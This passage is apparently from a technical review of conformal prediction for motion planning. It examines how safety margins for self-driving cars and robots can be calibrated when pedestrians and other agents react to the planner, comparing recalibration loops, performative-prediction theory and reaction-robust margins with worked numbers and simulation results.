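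In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with a predictor that forecasts the movement of all road users together in half-second steps. They fixed one car's path and predicted the others' responses, first using only what that car had already done and then using its entire future path. The main accuracy score rose by 3.7% in the first case and by 8.2% in the second. They attribute most of the additional gain to forecasts that make no sense as reactions.

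One example is a self-driving car that has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the rear car nearly always moves forward only after the front car has. A predictor given the entire plan to drive forward could therefore predict that the front car will move out of the way. The plan would then appear safe, but the self-driving car would hit the front car.

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) also changes one car's actions and calculates the others' responses step by step. In one example, a car brakes constantly for five seconds. A second car gets further as a result, which lets a third drive on earlier, while the forecasts for the remaining cars hardly change.

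### Causes that the recordings do not contain

Modelling events in the correct order solves the problem in the table if the pedestrian steps out first and the driver then brakes. It does not help if the driver brakes first because the pedestrian looked at him and nodded, and the recording contains only positions. The nod causes both the braking and the crossing, but because it isn't recorded, even a step-by-step predictor learns that braking makes people cross. Seff and colleagues state that their model can't rule out such hidden common causes.

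*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a related problem in planners that learn by imitation. Weather, road layout, traffic density and how engineers collected the data can affect both what the planner perceives and what the recorded driver did, so the planner may learn a connection between the two that disappears when someone intervenes.

Conditioning on the plan remains common because it has practical benefits. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner performed better when its predictor received the car's plan. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still takes the car's future motion as a known input. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) measures how much a forecast depends on the car's future action by replacing that action at test time,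 for instance with the average action from the training data. This test can show that a predictor uses the plan, but not that the plan affects what others do. A predictor trained on the table above would also pass, because its forecast depends strongly on a plan that has no effect.

For Wang and colleagues' controller, the size of the problem depends on how the simulated car drove during data collection, which they do not describe. If the car chose its inputs without regard to the pedestrians, π is the same for every path, and the errors for a given X stay the same, as they assume. If it was already avoiding pedestrians, its inputs contain information about their movements, and the calibrated margins can be too small for a planner that chooses the same inputs for other reasons. The controller plans only one second ahead, which limits the effect for human drivers, who need at least half a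 second to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes, according to a study cited by Seff and colleagues. An automated controller that reacts ten times a second does not have this delay.

In a simulator, the engineer can avoid the problem by drawing each sequence of inputs at random before the pedestrians move. On a public road, a car driven this way would sometimes keep its speed when someone stepped in front of it.

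## Recalibration after each policy change until the data stop shifting

If an engineer can't learn people's reactions from randomised driving, she can install the new policy, record how people respond and recalibrate, repeating these steps until the margin stops changing. If it does, her latest recordings come from almost the same distribution as the next encounter. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, instead reuses earlier calibration evidence when some situations become more frequent. This method applies only to a frozen controller and gives no guarantee for arbitrary changes that a new policy causes.

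Statisticians study such loops as performative prediction, a term Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes. For example, when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the loans affect who defaults, and the bank later retrains the model on those defaults.

### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Let D(f) be the distribution of the data when predictor f is in use. As Mahrous and Di Pietro restate the definition, a predictor f* is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on the data that f* itself produces. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, contrast this with the performative optimum, the predictor with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on its own data:

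stable: f* minimises E[loss(f, z)] over f, with z drawn from D(f*)

optimal: f_opt minimises E[loss(f, z)] over f, with z drawn from D(f)

Suppose a car's software forecasts that a pedestrian will cross with probability θ. The higher the forecast, the earlier the car slows down and the more people cross, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5θ. If the software starts with a forecast of 0, 20% of people cross. After retraining, it forecasts 20%, and 30% cross. The next forecasts are 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and they approach a stable forecast of 40%, where the forecast equals the share of people who cross.

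The stable point does not minimize the average squared error, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 there. If the software always forecast 0, only 20% of people would cross and the error would be 0.20. That forecast is wrong, but it makes the car drive in a way that deters people from crossing, which makes them more predictable. Most people would prefer the stable forecast here, but a stable point can also be bad. If the car never slows down because people always wait, and this is also why they wait, the forecasts are accurate and retraining changes nothing.

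Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the data shift little enough when the predictor changes. In the example, changing the forecast shifts the true probability by half as much, so each round halves the distance to the stable point.

### A loop of driving, recording and recalibrating

Binny and Dixit apply this idea to motion planning in *Who Moved My Distribution?*. The ego agent is a vehicle that predicts the others' movements with a neural network and plans by MPC. It has a separate margin q_κ for each number κ of steps that it looks ahead. The loop works as follows:

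1. The ego agent drives K encounters with its current margins, which are all zero in the first round.
2. For each encounter and each κ, the program finds the largest forecast error over the whole encounter.
3. The usual quantile rule turns the K errors for each κ into a newly calibrated margin q̂_κ.
4. The program mixes the old and new margins, q_next = (1 − γ)q + γq̂, where γ lies between 0 and 1.
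5. The loop repeats until the margins change by less than a set tolerance.

Step 4 smooths the margin to prevent large jumps. If the old margin is 2 m, the calibrated one is 0.9 m and γ is 0.8, the next margin is 1.12 m. However, this weighted average has no coverage guarantee of its own until the loop has settled. In the first round the old margin is zero, so with γ = 0.8 the vehicle gets only 80% of the calibrated margin.

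Binny and Dixit describe one round as a map from one distribution of trajectories to the next:

D_{r+1} = F(CP(D_r))

CP turns the distribution in round r into calibrated margins. F turns those margins into the distribution that results when the vehicle drives with them and everyone else reacts. A fixed point is a distribution D* that stays the same when CP and then F are applied to it.

To prove convergence, they measure how far apart two distributions are with the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance by which one has to move trajectories to turn one distribution into the other. If every pedestrian walks 10 cm further to the left, the distance is 10 cm. The proof needs two assumptions:

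|CP(D) − CP(D')| ≤ L_CP · W(D, D')

W(F(q), F(q')) ≤ L_MPC · |q − q'|

The first limits how much the margin changes when the trajectories change, and the second limits how much the trajectories change when the margin changes. Together they imply that each round multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most L_MPC · L_CP. If this product is 0.5, two distributions that start 1 m apart are at most 0.5 m apart after one round and 0.25 m apart after two. Whenever the product is below 1, the map is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from any starting point.

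The theorem covers the loop without smoothing. The effect of smoothing depends on how people react to a larger margin. Let g(q) be the margin computed from the recordings when the vehicle drives with margin q. Suppose people become calmer as the vehicle keeps more distance, so that g(q) = 2.2 − 1.2q. The fixed point is 1 m, but a loop that starts at 0.9 m moves to 1.12 m, 0.86 m and 1.17 m, and the swings keep growing. With γ = 0.5, the same loop moves to 1.01 m and 0.999 m and settles. Now suppose a larger margin makes the vehicle take detours that confuse people, so that g(q) = 1.2q − 0.2. The fixed point is again 1 m, but a loop that starts at 1.1 m moves steadily away from it, and smoothing only slows this down.

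### Are the two constants small enough?

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This is true if no single error changes by more than the distance between the distributions, because the margin can't change by more than that either. But the Wasserstein distance is an average, so a few errors can change by much more. Suppose 91% of pedestrians have a forecast error of 0.3 m and 9% have an error of 1.5 m. The margin for 90% coverage is 0.3 m. If a new policy makes another 2% hesitate, raising their error to 1.5 m, the margin also rises to 1.5 m. The average change over all pedestrians is only 2.4 cm, so L_CP would have to be at least 50 and L_MPC less than 0.02.

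For L_MPC, Binny and Dixit point out that the solution of an optimisation problem changes continuously if its cost is strongly convex and its constraints vary smoothly. But a vehicle avoiding another must pass on one side or the other, and a slightly larger margin can make it switch sides. The argument also covers only the ego agent's plan, whereas F includes everyone's reactions, and a pedestrian who switches from yielding to crossing changes path abruptly. Even where the change is continuous, it may be too large for the product to stay below 1. Binny and Dixit measured neither constant.

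Finally, the theorem assumes the calibrated margin is computed exactly from the distribution. In practice, the margin is estimated from a few hundred recordings and varies from round to round, so the loop can at best end up close to the fixed point.

### Two vehicles: a margin that was too large

Binny and Dixit tested the loop in simulation. In the first experiment, two vehicles started on a circle 10 vehicle lengths in diameter and usually had to reach the opposite side. Both planned with MPC and predicted each other's motion, but only the ego agent added a margin. The margin for each look-ahead step was allowed to be too small in at most 15% of encounters.

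They compared four methods. The first used no margin. The second calibrated once on 1,000 encounters that they had recorded without a margin, as Lindemann and colleagues would. The third used the same predictor but recalibrated in four rounds of 250 encounters. The fourth also retrained the predictor in each round, using another 250 encounters. On 200 test runs, the results were:

| Two vehicles | Collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success | Average time |
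|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 6.1 s |
| One-time calibration | 0.0% | 0.30% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.10% | 97.0% | 6.8 s |

A run succeeded if the ego agent reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. One-time calibration produced margins that were far too large. The prediction error exceeded them in only 0.30% of cases, although 15% would have been acceptable, and in one illustrated run the vehicles blocked each other. The margins were probably too large because the recordings contained many near-collisions with sudden evasive manoeuvres, which are hard to forecast. These encounters stopped once the ego agent kept its distance. The other vehicle therefore became easier to predict as it reacted to the ego agent, as did the pedestrians at the crossing who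 waited at the kerb for the steadier car.

One-time calibration was also the only method without collisions. All 19 of its unsuccessful runs failed because the ego agent did not arrive in time. Repeated calibration had six such runs and one collision, and with retraining there were three of each. These differences are too small to show that repeated calibration is more dangerous, but in this experiment it avoided more deadlocks without being any safer.

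### Three vehicles: a margin that was too small

The second experiment had three vehicles on a circle with a diameter of 15 units, and all three added margins. The target was now a miss rate of at most 10%.

| Three vehicles | Collisions | Misses (target 10%) | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 35.17% | – | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| One-time calibration | 2.33% | 40.40% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
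| Repeated calibration | 1.00% | 11.03% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 0.00% | 7.10% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

In this experiment, calibrating only once missed four times as often as it should have. The vehicles made larger detours around each other than in the recordings, and the predictor had seen few such detours. The same mistake, calibrating on vehicles that keep no margin, led to far too much caution in the previous experiment and far too little in this one.

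Most of the misses were harmless, since the reported collision rate was only 2.33%. That rate appears to be an average over vehicles, because all the collision rates in this experiment are multiples of 1/600 and there were apparently 200 runs with three vehicles each. If every collision involved two vehicles, 3.5% of runs had a collision.

The paper's abstract claims success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other methods based on conformal prediction. This is a relative increase, from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. The gain also depends on retraining the predictor. Repeated calibration alone succeeded slightly less often than one-time calibration and took two seconds longer, because its margins sent the vehicles on wider detours. The convergence theorem assumes a fixed predictor, so it doesn't cover the variant with retraining, which did best.

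Repeated calibration without retraining also missed 11.03% of the time, slightly above the 10% its target allows. With 200 runs, this could be chance. But Binny and Dixit also wanted the target to hold with 99% confidence regardless of which encounters were in the calibration set. With 250 recordings, that requires a margin that misses only about 6% of the time on average, so the true shortfall is probably larger than one percentage point.

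### A fixed point that the loop moves away from

In the three-vehicle experiment, repeated calibration met its stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit continued it past that point, the margins began to change again. They oscillated, and the swings grew in later rounds, especially with little smoothing. Most of the margins stayed near those of round 2. Binny and Dixit take this as a sign that a fixed point exists there, though they call it unstable.

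A contraction can't have an unstable fixed point, so at least one condition of the convergence theorem must have failed in this experiment. Random differences between sets of 250 recordings could explain small fluctuations, but not swings that grow. The stopping rule didn't detect the problem because it only checks whether the latest change was small, which is also true when a swing reverses.

A margin is safe enough if it is at least as large as the one required by recordings made while the car uses it. A fixed point, where the two are equal, is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose pedestrians dodge the car when its margin is 1 m or less, and the resulting recordings require a margin of 1.2 m. When the margin is larger, pedestrians ignore the car, and the recordings require only 0.8 m. Without smoothing, the loop alternates between 1.2 m and 0.8 m forever because there is no fixed point.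 But a car that keeps a 1.2 m margin is safe enough, since pedestrians then behave in a way that requires only 0.8 m.

### What protects people before convergence?

The safety guarantee in *Who Moved My Distribution?* applies to the policy at the fixed point. Someone has to drive all the earlier rounds first. An appendix gives the results for each round of repeated calibration with two vehicles:

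| Round | Collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.20% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.60% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.25% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% |

The first margin was so large that the other vehicle became much more predictable. The program then calibrated on these encounters and chose a margin so small that 13 of 200 test runs ended in a collision. The miss rate gave little indication of this danger. It was less than two percentage points above the target in round 2, and it met the target in round 3, when the collision rate was still five times as high as in round 4.

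Collisions also occur while the calibration data are being recorded. If the calibration runs had the same collision rates as the test runs, the 1,000 encounters in the four rounds included about 129 collisions, 106 of them before the ego agent had any margin. One-time calibration would have had about 430, because it made all its recordings without a margin. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but nobody could run either procedure on a street starting from a margin of zero.

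Smoothing doesn't solve this problem. Binny and Dixit used values of γ between 0.8 and 0.9, so the program followed each new calibration almost completely. A smaller γ would limit the change from one round to the next, but a loop that starts with no margin would then take more rounds to reach a large enough one. The engineer could run the early rounds in a simulator, as Huang and colleagues do for each plan, or enlarge the margin in advance so that the guarantee holds in every episode. The engineer could also watch for reactions during the drive.

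### Widening the margin when someone behaves unexpectedly

Prashar (2024) takes this third approach in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The car starts with margins derived from recordings in which vehicles hardly influence one another. During the drive, it compares its earlier forecasts with each vehicle's recent movements. If the error for a vehicle is larger than the calibrated limit, the car treats that vehicle as an outlier and widens only the margin around it.

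To decide how much wider the margin should be, the program needs an estimate of how the errors change when the other driver reacts. It has only one trajectory from that driver, which is far too little to estimate a distribution. Prashar therefore assumes that every calibration error R grows according to the distance d between the two vehicles:

R_new = R / (1 − a · exp(−d² / 2h²))

With a = 0.5, an error doubles when d is close to zero, grows by 44% at a distance of h and hardly changes beyond 3h. The denominator has the same form as the interaction potential in Trautman's joint model. The program then estimates how much the distribution of enlarged errors differs from the original one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It chooses a margin that keeps its coverage for every error distribution within that divergence of the calibration data.

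The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the assumed formula. If real drivers react more strongly than the chosen a and h imply, the true distribution lies outside the range that the margin covers. Under the formula, reactions always enlarge the errors, but in the two-vehicle experiment the errors shrank.

As with adaptive margins, the method detects a reaction only after the error has occurred. To detect more reactions, Prashar uses a tighter limit for outliers than for the margin, and gives less weight to the few very large calibration errors when setting that limit. He tuned it so that, with an allowed failure probability of 20%, about 20% of the cases in ordinary traffic counted as outliers. False alarms are therefore frequent by design, and they make the margin wider than necessary.

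Prashar tested the controller in a traffic simulator with learned drivers that could react to the ego agent. To make their behaviour less like the training data, he changed their speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles every four seconds. Outliers were frequent near the ego agent, which suggests that forecasts became worse during interactions, but they also occurred at distances where the ego agent should have had little influence. The detector responds to any unusual driver, whatever the reason. He reports that the original method of Lindemann and colleagues passed much closer to other vehicles and occasionally collided. A controller that always assumed the worst case often left the road when it had vehicles on both sides.

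### Starting from a safe threshold

Binny and Dixit's loop starts with no margin and enlarges it. Li and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from a threshold λ known to be safe and lowering it in steps, with a guarantee that covers every step.

In their framework, a larger λ is more cautious. After collecting data under the current threshold λ_old, the algorithm chooses the smallest λ for which

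estimated loss at λ + c + τ · (λ_old − λ) ≤ α

Here α is the tolerated average loss. The algorithm estimates the loss from the data it has just collected. The term c allows for random error in this estimate. The last term allows for people's reaction to the new threshold and grows with the size of the step. The algorithm stops when it can no longer take a large enough step.

Suppose λ is the car's margin and the loss is 1 if a pedestrian leaves it and 0 otherwise. The car currently keeps 2 m, α is 10%, c is two percentage points and τ is five percentage points per metre. The car may reduce its margin to 1 m only if a 1 m margin would have missed at most 3% of the recorded pedestrians, because adding two points for c and five for the 1 m change brings 3% to 10%. The miss rate is then at most 10% even if people react to the change as strongly as τ allows.

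The theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the loss stays below α in every round and ends up only slightly below it. This requires τ to be at least as large as the true strength of the reaction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this strength is typically unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the application. The engineer still needs some advance information about the reaction, but overestimating the strength only leads to smaller steps and more rounds.

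Each round also needs a lot of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest of the formulas for c, an allowance of two percentage points with a 1% chance of error requires about 6,600 encounters. Li and colleagues use sharper formulas in practice, and their main experiment had 2,000 samples per round. The experiment modeled a bank that automatically approves loans when the predicted risk of default is low enough. Li and colleagues used real credit records and simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough for approval. The loss stayed within the tolerated level of 0.3 when τ was at least as large as the reaction strength, which they found to be at most 1.38, and also for some smaller values of τ, including 0.5.

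The bank can begin by sending every application to a human reviewer, which rules out the errors that the loss counts. The corresponding threshold for a car is an infinite margin, but then the car can't drive. Recordings of people near a stationary car are weak evidence of how they treat a moving one, so τ would have to cover the entire change from standing to driving. An engineer would have to start from a wide finite margin and establish by other means that it is safe. The algorithm also never raises the threshold again, so if pedestrians change their habits after the algorithm has stopped, the engineer has to notice the change herself.

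### Coverage near a stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask what coverage a prediction region can have once retraining has settled, and how much data it takes to get there. They assume that the data distribution is L-sensitive, which means that

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g)

for any two predictors f and g, where TV is the total variation distance and d measures how different the predictors are. For a bank that changes its credit threshold, they can derive L. A new threshold affects only the applicants whose scores lie between the old and the new value. If a loan changes the probability of repayment by at most λ, and the density of scores is at most B, then L = λB.

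Their transfer theorem divides the problem into two steps. First, the engineer retrains until the predictor is within a distance ε of the stable one. She then keeps this predictor, collects fresh data under it and calibrates on them. The coverage under the stable distribution is at least

1 − α − Lε.

With α = 0.1, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%. The stable distribution is within Lε = 0.02, in total variation, of the one that the engineer's own predictor produces, so coverage is at most two percentage points below the 90% target.

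The second step is harmless for a bank because applicants in this model respond to the predictor and not to the width of the interval around its forecasts. A car's planner uses the margin, so the final calibration changes the policy and people react again. The theorem would apply if f included the margin, but then the engineer couldn't change the margin after collecting the fresh data. She can use those data as a test instead. If she keeps the margin fixed and it misses in at most 4 of 100 new, independent encounters, she can be 95% confident that its true miss rate under this policy is below 10%. This test works for any fixed policy, even if the loop hasn't converged.

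### Two environments that look the same

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both valid and useful prediction regions in every environment. Their argument uses two environments in which forecasting an event makes its true probability almost equal to the forecast. The true probability is slightly higher than the forecast in the first environment and slightly lower in the second. For 1,000 observations, the difference could be 0.05 percentage points, so a forecast of 50% would lead to a true probability of 50.05% in the first environment and 49.95% in the second.

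Repeated retraining slowly pushes the forecast up to 99.95% in the first environment and down to 0.05% in the second. At the stable point, the event almost always happens in one and almost never in the other, so a useful prediction in one is wrong in the other. But the engineer can't reliably tell the environments apart with 1,000 observations, whatever forecast she tries before then. The only prediction valid in both is "it will happen or it won't", which corresponds to an infinite margin. More data don't help, because for any number of observations, some pair of environments is too similar to tell apart.

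This describes the worst case, so recalibration may still work in a particular environment with L above 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend reducing L by limiting how strongly the predictions change decisions. For instance, a car could pass every crossing at the same low speed, whatever its margin.

### The price in data

If L is below 1, valid coverage is possible, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)², apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with a population that doesn't react, this is 4 times as many samples for L = 0.5, about 11 times for L = 0.7 and 100 times for L = 0.9.

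Feedback amplifies small estimation errors. In the earlier example, pedestrians crossed with probability 0.2 + 0.5θ, and the stable forecast was 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 40%. If the base rate were 0.21 instead of 0.2, the stable forecast would be 42%, so an error of one percentage point becomes two. With a reaction strength of 0.9, the same error becomes ten points. To keep the final error as small as it would be without feedback, the engineer then has to estimate the base rate ten times as accurately. Since accuracy grows with the square root of the sample size, this takes 100 times the data.

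One of the paper's two algorithms achieves this rate, which is the theoretical minimum, if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. The algorithm leaves out the early rounds, which still depend on the starting point, and averages the predictors from later rounds to reduce random error. Without these conditions on the loss, the other algorithm may need data in proportion to 1/(1−L)³.

In simulations with a simple Gaussian model, Mahrous and Di Pietro measured how many samples it took to bring coverage to within two percentage points of the target. The results fitted the formula 107/(1−L)² + 97, which gives about 200 samples for L = 0 and 525 for L = 0.5. The first term quadruples between these two values, but the total grows only 2.6 times because the other 97 samples don't depend on the feedback.

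### From loans to vehicles

The amplification of errors doesn't depend on the application, so it should also be expected when a car's margin affects its own calibration data. The total-variation argument behind the transfer theorem also applies. The threshold at L = 1 is harder to use because L has a unit when it is defined for a margin, whereas in the proofs the forecast and the outcome are both probabilities and L has no unit. A value of 0.5 per metre is the same as 0.005 per centimetre, so comparing the number with 1 doesn't show whether the loop will converge. The product L_MPC · L_CP has no unit and is a better guide, but nobody has measured it for a vehicle. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments, but for trajectories this requires estimating total variation, which is difficult.

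Their data requirement doesn't apply directly to Binny and Dixit's loop either, which has no analysis of how many recordings it needs. If the same factor applied, that experiment's 1,000 calibration encounters would become 100,000 at L = 0.9, and each would involve a vehicle whose margin was not yet final.

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their algorithms on synthetic models and on the credit data with simulated applicants, but not on a controller. In the credit experiment, repeated retraining followed by fresh calibration kept coverage close to 90% however strongly the applicants adapted. Strong adaptation required much wider intervals, which are easier to tolerate in lending than in driving.

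## A safety margin enlarged in advance for the expected reaction

Binny and Dixit's guarantee begins only once the margin has settled, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe. They calibrate the margin on the latest recordings and, before installing the next policy, add the largest distance the policy change could move a pedestrian. This widens the margin before anyone encounters the new policy, whereas Prashar widens it after a reaction has caused a forecast error.

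Each round, which they call an episode, has four steps:

1. The car drives past many pedestrians with the same plan, a sequence of inputs that it does not change during the encounter.
2. For each encounter, the program finds the largest forecast error. It calibrates a margin q_j on these errors.
3. The program adds an allowance for people's reaction to the next plan, which gives the next margin r_{j+1}.
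4. The planner computes the best plan that keeps this margin.

The predictor stays the same in all episodes.

### How far a new plan can move a pedestrian

The allowance rests on the assumption that people react gradually. If the car's inputs change a little, a pedestrian's path also changes only a little. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write this as

max over t of ‖y_t(π') − y_t(π)‖ ≤ β · ‖π' − π‖,

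where y_t(π) is the pedestrian's position at time t under plan π, and ‖π' − π‖ is the largest difference between the two plans' inputs at any time step. Suppose the inputs are velocities and β is 0.5 m per m/s. If the new plan never differs from the old one by more than 0.4 m/s, the pedestrian is always within 20 cm of where he would have been under the old plan.

The formula compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two plans. On a real street, the person can be observed under only one of them, so β is an assumption about people that cannot be checked directly against calibration data.

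If no one's path moves by more than 20 cm, no forecast error grows by more than 20 cm, and neither does the margin that covers 90% of the errors. The next margin is therefore

r_{j+1} = q_j + β · ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖.

In the crossing example, the reaction added 0.3 m to every score and coverage fell to 60%. An engineer who knew that nobody would move more than 0.3 m in reaction could have kept coverage at 90% by enlarging the margin from 0.9 m to 1.2 m.

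This technique is called adversarially robust conformal prediction. Gendler, Weng and colleagues developed it in 2022 to preserve coverage when an attacker slightly alters the data. Here, the engineer's own change of policy, rather than an attacker, alters the data.

The bound holds for every person and every possible new plan, so the engineer may use the calibration data to choose the new plan. Choosing it this way caused difficulties for reweighting and for margins by region. Here, the only requirement is that the old plan was fixed before she made the recordings.

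Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also want confidence in the particular calibration set that the engineer has, not only in the average over such sets. They therefore calibrate at a stricter failure probability:

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of recordings, and δ is the accepted probability that the calibration set is misleading. With α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 recordings, ᾱ is 6.1% and the margin is the 940th smallest error. With fewer than 170 recordings, the only valid margin is infinite.

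The resulting 95% confidence applies to one episode at a time. Over twenty updates, the 5% failure probabilities add up to 100%, so the union bound no longer guarantees that all twenty margins were large enough. An engineer who plans many episodes has to choose a smaller δ, which requires more recordings.

### A margin that depends on itself

The formula for r_{j+1} contains the next plan π_{j+1}, but the planner needs r_{j+1} to compute that plan. Let π*(r) be the best plan that keeps a margin of r. The program then needs a margin that satisfies

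r ≥ q_j + β · ‖π*(r) − π_j‖.

The implicit solver finds the smallest such margin by trial. Suppose the car now keeps a margin of 2 m, the recordings require 0.9 m, and β is 0.5 m per m/s. The program tries 1.1 m and runs the planner, whose new plan differs from the old one by up to 0.6 m/s. People could move by 0.3 m in response, so the required margin is 1.2 m and 1.1 m is too small. With 1.3 m, the plans differ by up to 0.5 m/s and the required margin is 1.15 m, so 1.3 m is enough. The program then narrows the range between 1.1 m and 1.3 m and ends at about 1.18 m. Every attempt requires a complete run of the planner.

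The explicit solver avoids these runs by assuming that the plan changes at most L_U times as much as the margin:

‖π*(r) − π*(r')‖ ≤ L_U · |r − r'|

Multiplying the two constants gives κ = β · L_U, the number of metres by which people might move when the margin changes by one metre. The requirement becomes r ≥ q_j + κ · |r − r_j|, and its smallest solution is

- shrinkage, if q_j ≤ r_j: r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ r_j) / (1 + κ)
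- expansion, if q_j > r_j: r_{j+1} = (q_j − κ r_j) / (1 − κ)

With L_U = 0.8 in the example, κ is 0.4 and the next margin is (0.9 + 0.4 × 2)/1.4 ≈ 1.21 m, slightly more than the implicit solver needed.

In one of the paper's experiments, the margin starts at 8 m, the recordings require 1.31 m and κ is 0.6. The next margin is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. Since the margin shrinks by 4.18 m, people could move by 0.6 × 4.18 ≈ 2.51 m, and the new margin covers both this movement and the original requirement (1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82).

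The shrinkage formula, like Binny and Dixit's smoothing, is a weighted average of the old margin and the calibrated one. Binny and Dixit chose the weight freely, but here the strength of the reaction determines it. With κ = 0.6, the calibrated margin has a weight of 62.5%. A stronger reaction reduces that weight and makes the steps smaller.

Enlarging the safety margin also changes the car's plan, so the new margin has to be larger than the one the recordings require. If the car keeps 1 m and the recordings require 1.2 m, then with κ = 0.6 the next margin has to be (1.2 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1.5 m.

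### Two conditions on κ

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require κ < 1 for the explicit update. If κ were 1.2, every extra metre of margin could make people move by another 1.2 m, and no enlargement would be enough. This problem arises only when the margin has to grow, and the shrinkage formula satisfies the requirement for any κ.

Convergence has a stricter condition. Let r* be the fixed point, the margin that the recordings require when the car already drives with it. Apart from calibration errors, the paper bounds the distance to r* by

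|r_{j+1} − r*| ≤ 2κ/(1 − κ) · |r_j − r*|.

The factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. With κ = 0.6 it is 3, so the theorem would allow the distance to triple in each episode.

The factor comes from the expansion formula. For shrinkage, the same proof gives 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6 and below 1 whenever κ < 1. If calibration were exact, a margin that started above r* would never fall below r*, so the program would never need to expand it. The condition κ < 1/3 is therefore probably stricter than necessary for a car that starts with a wide margin. With finite data, however, a calibration error can push the margin below r*, and the next expansion can overshoot.

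If β is large enough, the safety guarantee holds even when the loop never converges, because each new margin still includes its allowance. Shrinking the margin never worsens the car's performance, because every plan that keeps the larger margin also keeps the smaller one.

### A car and a pedestrian it pushes aside

In the first study, a simulated car drives towards a goal for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds while a pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s. Their positions follow

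x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1 · u_t

y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1 · (v_0 + φ(d) · e) + w_t,

where v_0 is the pedestrian's normal velocity, e is the direction from the car to the pedestrian, d is the distance between them and w_t is a small random term. The repulsion φ(d) = 1/(d² + 1) pushes the pedestrian away at 0.5 m/s when the car is 1 m away and at 0.1 m/s when it is 3 m away. The predictor deliberately omits this repulsion and always forecasts a straight walk. The car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian in 90% of encounters.

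Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recorded 1,000 encounters, called rollouts, in every episode and compared five rules for setting the margin:

| Rule | Recalibrates in every episode | Allows for the reaction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit solver | yes | yes | at the 90% target |
| Explicit solver | yes | yes | at the 90% target |
| Recalibration only | yes | no | near zero in early episodes, then recovers |
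| One calibration in the first episode | no | yes | falls to near zero |
| One calibration without interaction | no | no | falls to near zero |

With both solvers, the margin shrank from its wide starting value and settled at about 0.78 m, and the car met the 90% target for keeping its distance. The two rules that calibrated only once had margins of about 0.54 m, which let the car drive more efficiently but did not provide valid coverage.

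Coverage fell to nearly zero, rather than to 60% as in the crossing example, because these pedestrians are so similar. Over the whole encounter, the random term moves a pedestrian by only about 11 cm in each direction. When the car comes closer, it pushes all of them in much the same way, so nearly all of them leave the region. Real pedestrians differ more, so coverage would probably fall more gradually if the margin were slightly too small.

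Many of the pedestrians who left the region were probably in less danger than the forecast implied, because the repulsion always points away from the car. Low coverage therefore doesn't mean that the car hit all of them.

The fourth rule fails even though it allows for the reaction. Its allowance covers the change from the latest plan to the next, but its recordings come from the first plan. Once the plan stops changing, the allowance disappears, although people now react to a car that drives very differently from the one in the recordings. An allowance measured from the first plan would have been valid but much larger. The method therefore needs fresh recordings in every episode.

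In the fourth episode, the implicit solver's margin was about 0.80 m and the explicit solver's 0.78 m, which is puzzling. If both start from the same point with valid constants, the explicit solver can never give the smaller margin, because it uses an upper bound on the change of plan instead of the actual change. The difference is only 2 cm and the solvers had already followed different paths by then, so it could be harmless, but it could also mean that the κ in the explicit formula was too small.

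### Six quadcopters that already avoid each other

The second study used QuadSwarm, a simulator of small quadcopters. The ego quadcopter had to reach a goal among five others, which were trained by reinforcement learning with penalties for collisions. It also had a learned controller, which steered it towards the goal without using information about the others. A safety filter then changed each control input as little as possible to keep the ego quadcopter outside the margins around the others' forecast positions.

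The program recorded 200 flights per episode and used another 100 to test the margin. It used only the explicit solver because the implicit one would have required too many runs of the planner. The margin fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to 1.02 m after five, while coverage stayed above 90%. The ego quadcopter's path became straighter, and its reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

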